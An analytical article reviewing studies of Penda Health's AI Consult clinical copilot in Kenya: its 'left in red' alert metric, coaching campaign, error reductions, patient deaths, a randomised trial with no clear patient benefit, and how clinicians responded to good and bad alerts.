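Clinicians respond to AI Consult's alerts by changing the record rather than arguing with the model, which avoids much of the pressure that makes chatbots back down. However, the model may not take into account a good reason for an unusual treatment. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. Another said the advice on treatment kept changing.

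### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the rest, the software ran in *shadow mode*, checking each visit and storing the result without showing it to them. Penda could then see how often clinicians fixed a problem without a warning.

Its main measure was the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was red. Some red results disappear anyway as the clinician finishes the notes, so without the comparison to shadow mode, Penda could have credited the alerts with those corrections too.

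At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Clinicians might not have seen them, might have clicked through without reading, or might have disagreed. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool and coached others.
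- Teaching sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
- Each clinician learned their own left in red rate and which tenth of their colleagues it put them in. Many were surprised by their position.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians who used the tool well.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been recording prescriptions after the patient had already collected the drugs.

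The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable, so it's impossible to tell how much of the fall came from coaching or peer comparison. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to none, while those with the highest rates got worse towards the end.

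Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which any part of the record got a red alert when first checked fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

Ranking clinicians by how often they clear red alerts is risky, though. They can clear an alert by correcting the treatment, adding a sentence to the notes, or abandoning a sound plan. When the final check of the treatment was red, independent physicians found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 68% of cases. In the other 32%, the clinician may have been right to leave the plan alone, so a "left in red" rate of zero isn't necessarily a good target.

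### Fewer errors in the records

To see whether care had improved, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. During the seven weeks of coaching, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. In the month before coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance.

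The full study covered 39,849 visits according to the paper, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits for the AI group, while the paper's tables list 20,589, so the 39,849 total is probably the result of two swapped digits.

Errors remained common despite the relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. Even when AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green, the raters found a treatment error in 34% of cases. However, the raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was a treatment error scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

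The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Dividing the extra time by the reduction in treatment errors gives roughly 48 minutes of clinician time per treatment error avoided, although AI Consult also reduced other kinds of error.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, selected the physician raters, and advised on the tool's further development. Several authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. The raters didn't know which visits involved AI, which limits how much these interests could have affected the ratings, but there was still good reason to want a more independent trial.

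### Two deaths and the alerts before them

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have access to AI Consult. The software, running in shadow mode, produced several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely, which the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician was in the AI group. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen.

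Korom and colleagues conclude that correct use of AI Consult could potentially have prevented both deaths, and that users ignored critical alerts in some cases. But their account does not establish that the infant's clinician ignored an alert. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them, so the clinician may never have seen a warning. If so, coaching, which can help when clinicians ignore alerts, would not have fixed the problem.

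Nearly half of visits start with a red alert, so a red alert before a death is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The content of the alerts that preceded deaths is more persuasive, because they concerned the right problems. But AI Consult warned only the clinician. For an infant who needs oxygen, a system could also alert a second person if nobody acknowledges the message within a minute or so.

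The paper reports no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm. But in three of the AI group's seven safety reports, it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Safety reports also miss problems that no one notices or reports. The physicians who systematically reviewed the first version found harmful advice far more often than such reports would lead one to expect.

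### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

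The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

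Treatment failures were slightly more common in the AI group, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This could be because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. If clinics like Zimmerman had more failures regardless of AI, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but it moves the odds ratio from about 1.08 to 0.77, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on the statistical model. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which could give the false impression that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures.

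The records improved with AI Consult. Among the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in visit length seen in the first study did not recur.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them and mostly so in another 42.4%. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow the other 23.2%. The trial's flow diagram shows how these responses varied with the quality of the advice.

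| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected bad advice more often than good advice, but were about equally likely to follow either in full. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 42 bad alerts, but giving clinicians the final say did not reliably prevent bad advice from being followed.

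The share of alerts rated safe and appropriate (92%) is not a positive predictive value, because advice can be safe and appropriate without pointing to an error serious enough to interrupt a visit. Advice that is correct but unhelpful still takes time to read. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told Michigan Public that its recommendations help about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong.

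The panel judged 71.6% of clinicians' responses unjustified, but most of these (487 of 716) were partial responses rather than rejections. The panel considered 92% of full responses justified, but only 15% of partial responses and 8% of rejections.

Some of the partial responses may have been better than this suggests, because an alert can contain several recommendations. In an example OpenAI published, AI Consult flagged signs of anaemia in a patient with tonsillitis and recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering further tests and including anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final record shows no new tests. A strict reviewer could call this response partial, although the clinician had acted on the most important point. Clinicians may also have had reasons they didn't write down for not following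 a recommendation, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Uptake and overrides would both be easier to judge if each alert prompted the clinician to make one specific change or give a reason for not making it.

### Why better records did not clearly help patients

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Suppose that every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and that AI Consult prevents 13% of these errors, as it did in the first study. Failures would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall to 10 per 1,000. With the same assumptions about power and clustering, detecting the smaller fall would take nearly 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

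Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did, as Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Patients' reports can even make worse care look better. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drug they wanted.

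Clinicians did not always follow the alerts, which probably also reduced any benefit. The trial added no incentives to follow them, whereas the first study found clear reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors only during the coaching campaign. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult until four days before the trial, unless Penda kept the same groups from the first study. If they remembered what they had learned from the alerts, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller.

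Agweyu and colleagues suggest that care at Penda was already good, because the company audits records and gives clinicians feedback, and that this left less room for improvement. This explanation fits the low failure rate, but it's hard to reconcile with the first study, in which raters found treatment errors in more than half of the control visits. Either the raters counted many errors that rarely affect patients, or the care was not as good as Agweyu and colleagues suggest.

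A more troubling possibility is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with a similar assistant at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

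The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's feedback, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's.

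The Nigerian result may not apply to Penda, because the Nigerian health workers had a narrower role than Penda's clinical officers and knew that a physician would treat the patient anyway. But both of Penda's main findings on quality came from people reading records, the method that gave the more favourable result in Nigeria. Language models that rated the first study's records also found a larger reduction in treatment errors than physicians did (19–22%, compared with 13%), perhaps because clinicians had learned to write notes that language models rate highly.

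AI Consult sometimes changes what happens to a patient. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. The trial showed no detectable improvement in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, but these comparisons involved few patients.

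The small sample is enough to explain the trial's result, even if care changed. But better-rated records are not good evidence that patients benefited. A future trial could test the quality of care without needing 139,000 people by having a second clinician examine a sample of patients in each group, as was done in Nigeria.

### How far clinical officers resemble senior specialists

Clinical officers have formal authority over AI Consult because they make the final decision even when it objects. In other respects they are quite unlike senior specialists. Njeri compared AI Consult to "having a superior" who says when she could do better, so she seems to see the tool as senior to her.

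A specialist would probably be harder to persuade. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians who felt confident about a case often didn't ask for AI Consult's feedback, and specialists feel confident about more cases. They would also often have better grounds for rejecting an alert.

The same model's alerts would be less accurate in a specialist's clinic. The checker in the earlier example was right in 27% of its warnings when 2% of orders were wrong. If 57% of treatments were wrong, as the raters judged in Penda's control group, the same checker would be right in 96% of its warnings. AI Consult interrupted almost half of visits, yet clinicians acted at least partly on most of its red alerts, perhaps because so many of those visits did need a change. A cardiologist who received as many alerts would see many more false ones and might soon stop reading them.

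Penda's solutions to delays, repeated pop-ups and late warnings should be useful in any clinic. Its coaching campaign is harder to copy elsewhere, because it relied on managers who could track how each clinician responded to the alerts and rank clinicians against their peers. Senior specialists may have more power to refuse such monitoring, and neither study tested how they would respond.
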